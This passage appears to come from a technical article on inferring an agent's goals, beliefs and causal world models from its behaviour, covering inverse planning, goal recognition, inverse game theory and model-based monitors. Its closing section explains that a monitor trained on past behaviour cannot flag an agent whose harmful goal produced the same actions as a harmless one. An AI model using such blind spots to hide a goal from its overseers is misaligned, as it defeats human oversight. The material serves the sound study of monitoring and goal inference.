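Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 10,000 bits long. Any program that produces a planner and reward function explaining that policy can produce the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. But a few extra instructions turn the policy's program into the fully rational explanation, in which the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and the planner chooses the action with the highest reward. The reversed and indifferent explanations are just as easy to build, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

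The reasonable explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from errors. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

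If the conjecture is right, a Bayesian who favours simplicity could become confident in the wrong answer. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the reasonable explanation is 20 bits longer than the fully rational one, the prior odds against it are about a million to one. No observation would change those odds, because both explanations make the same predictions.

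Another part of the argument does not need the conjecture. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the policy stays the same and the program grows by only a few bits. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish between a person who wants coffee and one who wants to avoid it but plans as if they wanted it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the right explanation the shortest code, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

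False beliefs can hide a goal even when the agent is rational. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the unlikely pair. An observer could tell which explanation is right by inspecting whether Alice reached her decision by calculating from the cards or by judging Bob's behaviour, but would need to know what each step in her brain represents.

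### Assuming or learning the agent's mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of them.

An observer who correctly assumes how an agent is irrational can learn a lot about its rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent would move away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows it is overoptimistic can tell which reward is larger.

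Shah and colleagues tested whether a network could learn an agent's mistakes instead of assuming them. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Some agents were optimal, some considered only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also chose actions with softmax noise. A neural network served as the planner.

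In one version, the network learned how the agent planned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 kinds of agent:

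| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume that the agent follows the softmax rule | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards with no such start | 3% |

The method in the last row was the best at predicting actions, even though it learned almost nothing about the agent's goals. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% for the method with known rewards and 64% for the one that started from an optimal planner.

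Known rewards help for the same reason that a known push helps to reveal a block's mass, because they fix one of the factors that could otherwise compensate for another. But the method also assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in every task, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption for people. Its flexibility also made it less effective for optimal agents, where the network trained on known rewards recovered 87% of the maximum reward, compared with 98% for an exact planning algorithm. For softmax agents, the same algorithm recovered only 9%, because it assumed the wrong kind of behaviour.

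### Known goals and correct beliefs may still not be enough

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent pursues it competently, may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

They describe an agent's beliefs with a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from some of the others and from unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing the value. For example, patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure may differ in other ways from patients who have it because of a drug.

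In this framework, a belief is any probability that the agent's model implies. Bellot and colleagues claim only that this model correctly describes the agent's behaviour, not that the agent literally contains it. They call an agent grounded in an environment if, for every available decision, its model gives the right probabilities to everything observed there. A grounded agent may still be wrong about an intervention it has never encountered.

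### Two models that recommend opposite treatments

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well, and the AI tries to maximize the average of Y. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only blood pressure and outcomes, not types.

The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows two models the AI might have learned. The first number in each pair is the outcome under treatment 0, and the second is the outcome under treatment 1.

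| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes (both models) | Outcomes with Z fixed at 1, model A | Outcomes with Z fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the ordinary data, and treatment 1 is better for the ordinary population under both. With blood pressure fixed, treatment 1 is still better under model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is never naturally 1, so more data from ordinary patients would not show which model the AI has learned.

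### When can an observer rule out a decision?

The data do narrow the possibilities. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 make up 40% of the population, and the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half, so they add 0.4 to treatment 1's average outcome and 0.2 to treatment 0's. The other 60% of patients could all do well or all do badly under either treatment. The AI must therefore believe that treatment 1's average outcome is between 0.4 and 1, and that treatment 0's is between 0.2 and 0.8.

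In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the AI believes that treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Either treatment could seem worse to the AI, so the observer can't rule out either one.

In general, an observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better even in the alternative's worst case and the decision's best case. Suppose a share q of patients naturally have the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that among them treatment 1 succeeds at rate a and treatment 0 at rate b. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if

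qa > qb + (1 − q)

In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so q would have to exceed two thirds. Even if treatment 1 always worked for these patients and treatment 0 never did, q would have to exceed one half. An observer can therefore make firm predictions only when the new situation resembles something common in the old one.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of condition is exact. If a decision fails it, then under some model that fits all the data, that decision is at least as good as every alternative in the comparison. They also extend the condition to agents that receive information about each case before deciding.

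### What happens under weaker assumptions

The same example shows how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. In the table below, −1 means that the data do not limit the AI's preference at all.

| Situation | Worst case for treatment 1 | Worst case for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z fixed at 1, AI grounded and maximizing the observed outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's beliefs about the training data may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
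| AI pursues a proxy that is favourable in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population in which 90% have Z = 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about Z has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

If the agent pursues a proxy and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the observed outcome, both numbers become −1. An agent that only roughly maximizes its utility is also harder to predict, because it may choose a slightly worse option.

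Extra knowledge narrows the range. If the AI had already learned what the treatments do in patients who take the second drug, its preference would be fully determined. Knowing that certain variables share no hidden common cause can also narrow the range.

The results also require unlimited data, no feedback loops between variables, and a record in which the agent tries each decision at least some of the time in every kind of case. This last requirement resembles conditional action excitation.

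### Does the agent believe it is being fair or causing harm?

Some questions about an agent's beliefs concern what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For example, one definition calls a decision fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose patients in one group have an average outcome of 0.7 under some treatment. The AI might believe that their average would have been anything from 0 to 1 had they belonged to the other group. The gap it perceives could then be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3, a range that always includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI believes it is being unfair, or even that it believes it is close to fair.

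Harm raises a similar problem. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if the patient would have done better under the default. Suppose treatment 0 is the default. It works for 40% of ordinary patients, and treatment 1 fails for 40%. The two 40% groups could be the same patients or entirely different ones, so the AI might believe that choosing treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients. In the table of patient types, it harms only type 3, who make up 20% of patients.

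The paper's introduction states that behaviour cannot reveal an agent's view of either harm or fairness. This is too strong for harm, because behaviour does limit what the agent can believe. An observer who saw treatment 1 fail for only 2% of patients would know that a grounded AI can't believe the treatment harms more than 2%.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Other theorems show that an agent's behaviour can reveal its world model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents that perform well under a large set of changes to their environment. The proof, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, relies on finding the point where an agent switches from one decision to another.

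The method works on the medical AI. Suppose an experimenter gives the second drug to a random share α of patients, and tells the AI the share but not which patients received it. Under model B, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2 in ordinary patients and −0.4 in patients who take the drug. Its average advantage is

0.2(1 − α) − 0.4α

This is zero when α is one third, so an AI with model B switches to treatment 0 at that point, while an AI with model A never switches. An observer who sees a switch at one third and knows the ordinary advantage of 0.2 can solve for the AI's belief about the drug, which is −0.4.

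The general proof repeats this with many pairs of interventions, some of which hide information from the agent. If the agent always chooses optimally, the exact causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility can be recovered from its choices, except in rare cases such as exact ties. If it falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

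The theorem covers single decisions that do not change the variables that the utility depends on. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions.

### Recovering a model from many goals

An observer can also keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that is given goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

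Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that pressing a button opens a door. The observer asks the agent to press the button 20 times and to bet, with its first action, on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. If p is 0.35, the chance of at most six openings is 42% and the chance of at most seven is 60%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 6 and on "at most k" when k is 7, and from this switch the observer can infer that p is about a third.

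Longer sequences give more precise estimates. If an agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal of depth up to n, its policy determines each transition probability p with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the maximum error is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one needs about twice the depth for the same precision. Richens and colleagues report that their method can also recover accurate models from agents that strongly violate these competence requirements.

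The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If p is 0.001, the maximum error at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this depth without knowing how likely a rare event is. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an optimal agent that cares only about the next state place no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

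### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, but δ must now be below one half. This is because an agent that picks between the two bets by tossing a coin reveals nothing through its choices, yet always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent.

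Simpler goals can give faster results when the agent's choices are not random. Cifuentes compares a run of successes with a run of failures. If an optimal agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row, then p must be between about 0.188 and 0.204. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same. It holds even though such an agent may never know whether it has achieved its goal, because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the required events have happened. It needs to know p only to decide which way to bet at the start.

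Cifuentes points out that the agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities if its goals referred only to observations. Two environments that are observationally equivalent under every possible sequence of actions give each such goal the same chance of success, so the same policy is optimal in both. For example, an agent whose goals concern only the positions of coasting blocks needs to know c/m but not the mass, so its competence would not show that it had learned the mass.

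### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The negative and positive results give the observer different information:

| Result | What the observer knows or assumes | What the observer watches | What this determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The environment | The entire policy | Nothing about the goal |
| Bellot and colleagues | The goal, and that the agent is competent in training | Decisions in the training environment | A range of possible preferences elsewhere |
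| Richens and Everitt | The goal, and that the agent is competent under many interventions | Responses to those interventions | A causal model of what affects the goal |
| Richens and colleagues | Each goal, and that the agent is competent at many of them | Responses to those goals | The environment's transition probabilities |

Assuming that an AI is competent after an intervention is a much stronger assumption than assuming it is competent in training. Suppose model A correctly describes the patients who take the second drug. An AI with model B would then choose treatment 0 and lose 0.6 in average outcome. The positive theorem excludes this AI by assumption, but Bellot and colleagues allow for it because nobody has yet tested the AI on these patients.

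The positive theorems also require an experimenter who can tell the agent which intervention or goal applies. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that are not told this and have to work out their situation from experience, so any knowledge of the world must be in their memory. Levine notes that recovering a causal model from an agent's responses does not show whether or how the agent represents that model internally.

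Knowing the goal is essential to these methods. Suppose the medical AI treats each use of treatment 1 as having a cost of 0.15, and the observer doesn't know this. If the AI believes that treatment 1 is better by 0.05 in patients who take the second drug, it will still switch to treatment 0 when a third of patients take it, because

0.2 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.15

An observer who assumed the AI cared only about outcomes would infer a belief of −0.4 and wrongly conclude that the AI thinks treatment 0 works better in those patients.

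## Can intentions be told apart early, or among several interacting agents?

An observer may know how an agent plans, what it believes and which goals it might have, and still have to wait to learn which goal it is pursuing. Suppose the best routes from a house to a library and to a station are the same for the first six of ten steps. A walker's first six steps fit both destinations equally well, so the odds between the two are the same as at the start, and a more precise recording would not change them.

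### Goal recognition as inverse planning

Goal recognition means inferring which of a known list of goals an agent is pursuing. One approach, inverse planning, works out how the agent would act under each goal and compares the results with what it did. Each observed action multiplies the odds between two goals by its Bayes factor, the ratio of the action's probabilities under those goals. The walker's first six steps each have a Bayes factor of 1, so they leave the odds unchanged. If the walker always takes the best route, the seventh step shows which goal it is pursuing.

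*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures how long an agent's goal can stay hidden in an environment. The measure, called worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an agent can take while still following a best route to more than one goal. For the walker, it is six steps. The definition assumes that agents act optimally, that actions have predictable results, and that the observer sees everything.

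Their main example is an airport where passengers head for a domestic or an international gate. In a simple version, both gates are four steps forward and two steps to the side, one on the left and one on the right. A passenger can walk four steps forward before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier that blocks the first step forward makes passengers turn left or right immediately, which cuts the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 and leaves both gates six steps away.

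The worst case may be rare, because only one of the 15 shortest routes to each gate begins with four steps forward. A passenger who picks one of these routes at random takes an average of 1.3 steps forward before turning.

Keren and colleagues compute the measure by having planning software find routes for two imaginary passengers, one heading to each gate. The software counts each step they take together as slightly less than a full step, so they stay together as long as they can, and the point where they separate gives the measure. The reduction must be too small to make a detour worthwhile, which in the airport means less than a sixth of a step.

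They also searched four families of standard planning problems for actions that could be removed without lengthening the best route to any goal. Within a 30-minute limit, the better of their two search methods shortened the worst case in between 9% and 47% of the problems, depending on the family. Where it succeeded, it shortened the worst case by an average of one step in one family and about 3.4 steps in the others. Redesign can therefore help a lot, but many environments have no such easy fix.

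### Suboptimal and noisy agents

The airport barrier works only if passengers insist on a shortest route. Suppose they tolerate up to two extra steps. A passenger can then step right, forward and back to the left, walk three more steps forward, and still reach either gate in eight steps. The goal stays hidden for six steps, with or without the barrier:

| Passengers | Worst case without barrier | Worst case with barrier |
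|---|---|---|
| Always take a shortest route | 4 steps | 0 steps |
| Accept up to two extra steps | 6 steps | 6 steps |

Keren et al. extend the measure to agents that deviate from the best route, by mistake or on purpose (*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*). *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) computes it from a model of how the agent actually behaves, which may include discounting future rewards at a rate that changes over time. The goal can stay hidden longer if the observer misses some actions, and *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* proposes placing sensors where they shorten the worst case. Designers can also use such methods to hide goals, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes goal privacy among its aims.

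An observer who allows for suboptimal behaviour needs a way to weigh it. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) reviews a method by Ramírez and Geffner that ranks goals by how much the observed actions lengthen the plan for reaching each one. If a passenger's first step is to the right, it adds nothing to the route to the right-hand gate but adds two steps to the route to the left-hand gate. If the probability of a plan falls by a factor of e for each extra step, the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of the right-hand gate.

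Noise usually delays recognition. Suppose that, after the shared stretch, the library is to the left and the station to the right, and the walker moves towards the true destination 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. Each step multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the place it leads towards. An observer who starts from even odds and wants to be 95% sure needs to see three more steps one way than the other, which takes about five steps on average.

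But noise can also reveal a goal while the routes to each goal are still the same. Suppose people catching a train pause at 10% of steps and people going to the library pause at 20%. Six steps without a pause then have a probability of 0.9⁶ for the train and 0.8⁶ for the library, which shifts the odds towards the train by a factor of about 2. This works only if the observer knows how each goal affects pausing. Otherwise, the observer would mistake a brisk walker going to the library for someone late for a train.

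### When an intention looks like physics

Intentions can also cause errors in a model meant only to learn how the world works. Suppose two cars, A and B, repeatedly meet at a bridge with room for one. The drivers settle who goes first with a hand signal that isn't in the recording. Each driver goes first half the time while the other waits, so they never crash.

A model that uses only A's action would predict that going is safe. A planner using this model would send A onto the bridge regardless of the signal, and A would meet B half the time. The signal is a confounder, a common cause of A's action and of something else that affects the outcome, here B's action.

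Now suppose that in 20% of decisions, chosen independently for each driver, the driver ignores the signal and goes or waits at random. In a simulator, where crashes are harmless, 1,000 meetings would look like this on average:

| A | B | Always follow the signal | 20% random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Waits | 500 | 410 |
| Waits | Goes | 500 | 410 |
| Goes | Goes | 0 | 90 |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 90 |

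A still goes 500 times, and 90 of those meetings end in a crash, so the crash rate when A goes is 18%. This still understates the risk if A went regardless of the signal, because A usually goes when B has agreed to wait. To find that risk, we need to weight B's actions by how often B takes them overall. B goes half the time, and the cars crash whenever both go, so the risk is 50%.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, proves that this correction works in general under certain assumptions. Write a for one agent's action, b for the actions of all the others, h for the recorded history and s′ for the next state. The formula is

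P(s′ | do(a), h) = Σ_b P(s′ | a, b, h) P(b | h)

where do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the action to a.

The proof extends the sequential backdoor condition from causal inference. At each step, this condition requires the recorded variables to block every path that links an action to the outcome through a common cause. The history may be enough to do this when there is only one agent. When several agents share an intention, it also affects the outcome through the other agents' current actions, so the recorded variables must include those actions too.

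Ghosh makes three main assumptions about how the demonstrations arise:

- The next state depends only on the recorded history and everyone's actions, apart from independent noise.
- The agents act simultaneously, so that no agent's action directly causes another's in the same step.
- Hidden intentions may coordinate the agents' actions.

The formula depends heavily on the first assumption, which means that a model given both cars' actions doesn't need to know the signal to predict a crash. Such a model still fails on the original recordings, but only because the cars never both go at once, so the recordings contain no example of what would happen if they did. This is a lack of conditional action excitation. If drivers who mean to yield also edge towards the kerb, and the recording omits this, the intention affects the outcome through something other than the recorded actions, and the formula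 no longer applies.

### Experiments on implicit causal world models

Ghosh tested the approach on three simulated tasks. In the first, agents must open two doors in the right order. In the second, they must reach their goals without colliding. In the third, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other and must use a recess in the wall. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations, with a share σ of their actions replaced by random ones.

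The PCMCI+ algorithm then searched the recordings for causal links by testing whether each earlier variable still helped predict a later one once others were known. Ghosh kept only links across time steps, assuming that physical effects take at least one step and that intentions coordinate actions only within a step. The resulting causal graph became a mask that controls how strongly each input can influence the neural network's predictions. The causal model is implicit in the sense that nobody has to draw the graph by hand.

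As σ rose, the recovered graphs became more accurate in every task, including navigation with two, three and four agents. Prediction error under an adversarial policy, very different from the demonstrations, fell by up to a factor of 100.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Among models trained with the same σ, the correlation disappeared, and a network with no graph did as well as one with the mask. Random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions, so the graphs were not the main reason for the better predictions. The graph helped when information was missing. In a stretched version of the door task with partial observation, the masked model's error was 0.53 times that of the network without a graph. Deliberately corrupting the mask made predictions worse in every group of environments.

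Random actions did not prepare the models for new layouts. When Ghosh rearranged the space, the typical error rose to 1.9 times its level on the training layout for σ = 0.01, and to 5.3 times for σ = 0.99. That difference may arise partly because models trained on more random data started from a lower error. When only the rule of motion changed, the error barely changed.

These models learn how the world responds to actions, not what the agents intend, and the two aims conflict. If an agent with two actions chooses uniformly at random with probability σ and otherwise follows its goal, a single action shifts the odds between two opposite goals by 9 to 1 when σ is 0.2, but by only 1.02 to 1 when σ is 0.99. Randomness also disrupts the cooperation that a model may need to observe, an effect Ghosh saw most clearly in the corridor. Ghosh suggests targeted random actions instead of uniform ones,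 and advises against using uniform random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

### Why equilibrium play fits many payoffs

Inferring goals is harder when agents respond to one another, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Game theory describes their goals with payoffs, one number per player for each combination of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) ask which payoffs could have produced an observed equilibrium. They work with correlated equilibria, a broader class that includes Nash equilibria and in which a mediator may coordinate the players.

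Each equilibrium gives a set of linear inequalities on the agents' payoffs, requiring that no agent can gain by deviating. As with a single agent, trivial solutions such as payoffs of zero always satisfy these inequalities, so the observer needs further assumptions to rule them out.

Interaction adds another gap. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. Both of these sets of payoffs for the first hunter fit:

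| First hunter | Second hunter | Payoff, version 1 | Payoff, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 2 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 | 0 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | −1 |

If the second hunter switches to the hare, the first will switch too under version 1 but keep hunting the stag under version 2. The recordings contain no evidence about this because the second hunter never switched.

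Noisy players reveal more, as a softmax agent did when acting alone. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that bounded rationality can make a player's payoffs easier to learn. But noisy choices reveal only payoffs averaged over what the opponent does. Suppose a driver at a junction follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, and the other car gives way with probability q. If the driver's gain from going instead of waiting is g₁ when the other car gives way and g₂ when it does not, the log-odds of going are

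q g₁ + (1 − q) g₂

When q is 0.5, a driver who gains 4 in the first case and loses 2 in the second goes as often as one who gains 1 in both:

| g₁ | g₂ | Goes if q = 0.5 | Goes if q = 0.9 | Goes if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 73% | 97% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The first driver fears a collision and the second ignores the other car. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that ambiguity about such motives can affect decisions as well as explanations. In some games, if an observer sees the other player respond to only one fixed strategy, no amount of data guarantees that the observer can find a good strategy against that player.

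An observer can miss this problem by assuming that payoffs are the sum of one part that depends on the driver's action and another that depends on the other car's. Under that assumption, g₁ must equal g₂, so the driver seems not to care about collisions. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recordings of several agents, instead looks for one compatible set of rewards and does not claim to recover the true ones.

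### How much must the opponents vary?

In the junction example, two values of q are enough to determine g₁ and g₂, but they should be far apart. To estimate g₁ − g₂ for the first driver with a standard error of 1, an observer would need about 60 decisions at each of q = 0.1 and q = 0.9. With q = 0.5 and q = 0.51, the observer would need about 100,000 at each.

*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) examines what is needed to infer payoffs when actions also affect the future. In its smallest example, with two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, the firm has eight unknown payoffs. Determining them up to a constant requires at least three different rival policies and two different rules for how actions change the state. Observing choices under new rules shows how much of a choice reflects future prospects, but it cannot replace missing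 variation in the rival's behaviour.

With more rivals, the amount of data needed depends heavily on whether their effects simply add up. Suppose two rivals each enter a market with probability 0.5, and both probabilities rise to 0.6. The chance that both enter rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Two separate effects would account for 0.10 of that 0.11 increase, and only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 is specific to the combination. Liu and Lin prove that if rivals' policies vary ten times less, estimating separate effects equally well takes about 100 times as much data, and estimating the joint effect of two rivals takes about 10,000 times as much. Adding more transition rules does not remove this extra data requirement.

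Real markets may offer little variation. Liu and Lin examined 241 US airline routes on which both American and Southwest appear, and found Southwest active in 95.4% of the quarterly records. Even for the best-determined payoff difference that depends on a rival, the range of plausible values was about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to the same width would take roughly 35 times as much information.

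### Changing the strategies, the rules or the payments

An observer who takes part in the game can create the missing variation. Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, as when rangers plan patrols and a poacher reacts. Their algorithm repeatedly chooses the patrol strategy expected to draw the most informative response, measured by Fisher information, and updates its estimate of the poacher's payoffs. The rangers' loss from acting on the estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods given samples of equilibrium play.

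Changing the rules of a game can also help an observer infer the players' preferences. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who choose routes each day while some roads are closed. Each day's equilibrium adds inequalities that the same preferences must satisfy, which can narrow the set of preferences consistent with the observations. They show that an observer who knows the rules can efficiently find compatible payoffs for many common kinds of game. If the observer must also infer the game's structure, such as which players affect one another, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

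These methods assume that the players have reached an equilibrium, which real data may contradict. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) choose payoffs that minimize how much the players could have gained by deviating, instead of requiring that gain to be zero. In simulated competition between firms, their method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an established approach gave degenerate estimates.

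*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the equilibrium assumption. It assumes only that each agent learns from experience well enough to do about as well, in the long run, as if it had always played its best single action. A principal observes the agents and pays them according to what they do.

If an agent values action A at 0.3 more than action B, paying it 0.3 extra for B makes it indifferent. A principal who makes such payments can learn the agent's preferences by repeatedly adjusting them to keep the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. The average payments settle at the amounts that cancel the agent's preferences. Raising the payment until the agent switches can give the wrong answer, because a learning agent also responds to past payments. With several agents, the principal also sends signals that let it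 study one agent at a time.

Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Even then, the payments show only how an agent compares its own actions, given what the others do. For example, if a driver's wish that the other cars would stay at home adds the same amount to the value of going and of waiting, the payments don't show it.

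## What can a monitor conclude about an agent it watches?

Someone who supervises an agent needs to know whether to let it continue, but rarely needs its whole reward function. A model-based monitor helps by predicting what the agent will do, or what its sensors will read, and comparing the prediction with what happens. Engineers call the difference the residual.

In fault diagnosis, the branch of control engineering concerned with breakdowns in machines, detection means finding that something differs from the prediction, and isolation means finding which hidden cause explains the difference. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) adds that operators need an estimate of the fault's size, because a partial failure may call for a different response from a total one.

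### Detecting a difference

Faults are rare and varied, so engineers seldom have recordings of all of them. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) therefore trains networks only on recordings of a healthy engine and treats a significant residual as a sign of a fault.

A small fault may disappear in the noise of any single reading. Jung's remedy is to add up the residuals r over time:

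T(t) = max(0, T(t−1) + r(t) − ν)

The allowance ν pulls the total back towards zero while the machine is healthy. Suppose the residual averages 0 on a healthy machine and 0.3 on a faulty one, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. With ν = 0.15, the total rises by about 0.15 per step once the fault appears, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 6 after roughly 40 steps. On a healthy machine, a false alarm would take thousands of steps on average.

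The same sum could track how far an agent's actions depart from a world model's predictions, but summing over a longer period helps only if there is some difference to add up. Suppose an agent had a harmful goal all along, and that goal led to the same actions as a harmless one throughout the recordings. A monitor that learned from those recordings will predict the agent well, and its residual will stay near zero. The absence of an alarm is then evidence that the agent still behaves as it did in the recordings, which is reassuring only if there was independent reason to trust it then.

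An alarm can also be misleading because the monitor's model may be wrong. A learned model can make much larger errors on actions that were rare in its training data, so an unusual but harmless action may produce a large residual.

### Isolating the cause

Jung calls one fault isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not the second. Suppose a delivery robot that usually goes straight at a junction turns left one day. Its monitor computes two residuals. One compares the robot's actual turn with the turn its software commanded, and the other compares the commanded turn with the best route to the hospital.

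| Hidden cause | Actual against commanded turn | Commanded turn against best route |
|---|---|---|
| Steering fault | Differs | Agrees |
| New destination | Agrees | Differs |
| False belief that the usual road is closed | Agrees | Differs |

The monitor can distinguish a steering fault from the other two causes, but it can't tell a new destination from a false belief because both produce the same pattern. A third residual, comparing the robot's stored map with the real roads, would separate them if the monitor can read the map. Waiting might also separate them, because a robot whose destination is still the hospital will turn back towards it.

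According to the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), engineers can check whether each fault is detectable on its own, but isolability depends on all the faults together. If nobody had thought of the false belief, the table would have had two rows, and the left turn would have shown that the agent had a new destination. With the false belief added as a third row, the same data no longer justify that conclusion.

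Engineers get their extra residuals from redundancy. When a model has more equations than unknowns, some of the equations are enough to calculate the unknowns, and each remaining equation provides a check. Jung builds each network around a different part of the engine's air path, so that the pattern of residuals indicates which part is faulty. An agent's actions alone don't provide these extra equations, because different combinations of goal, beliefs and decision rule can produce the same actions.

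### A harmful goal with a probability of 1%

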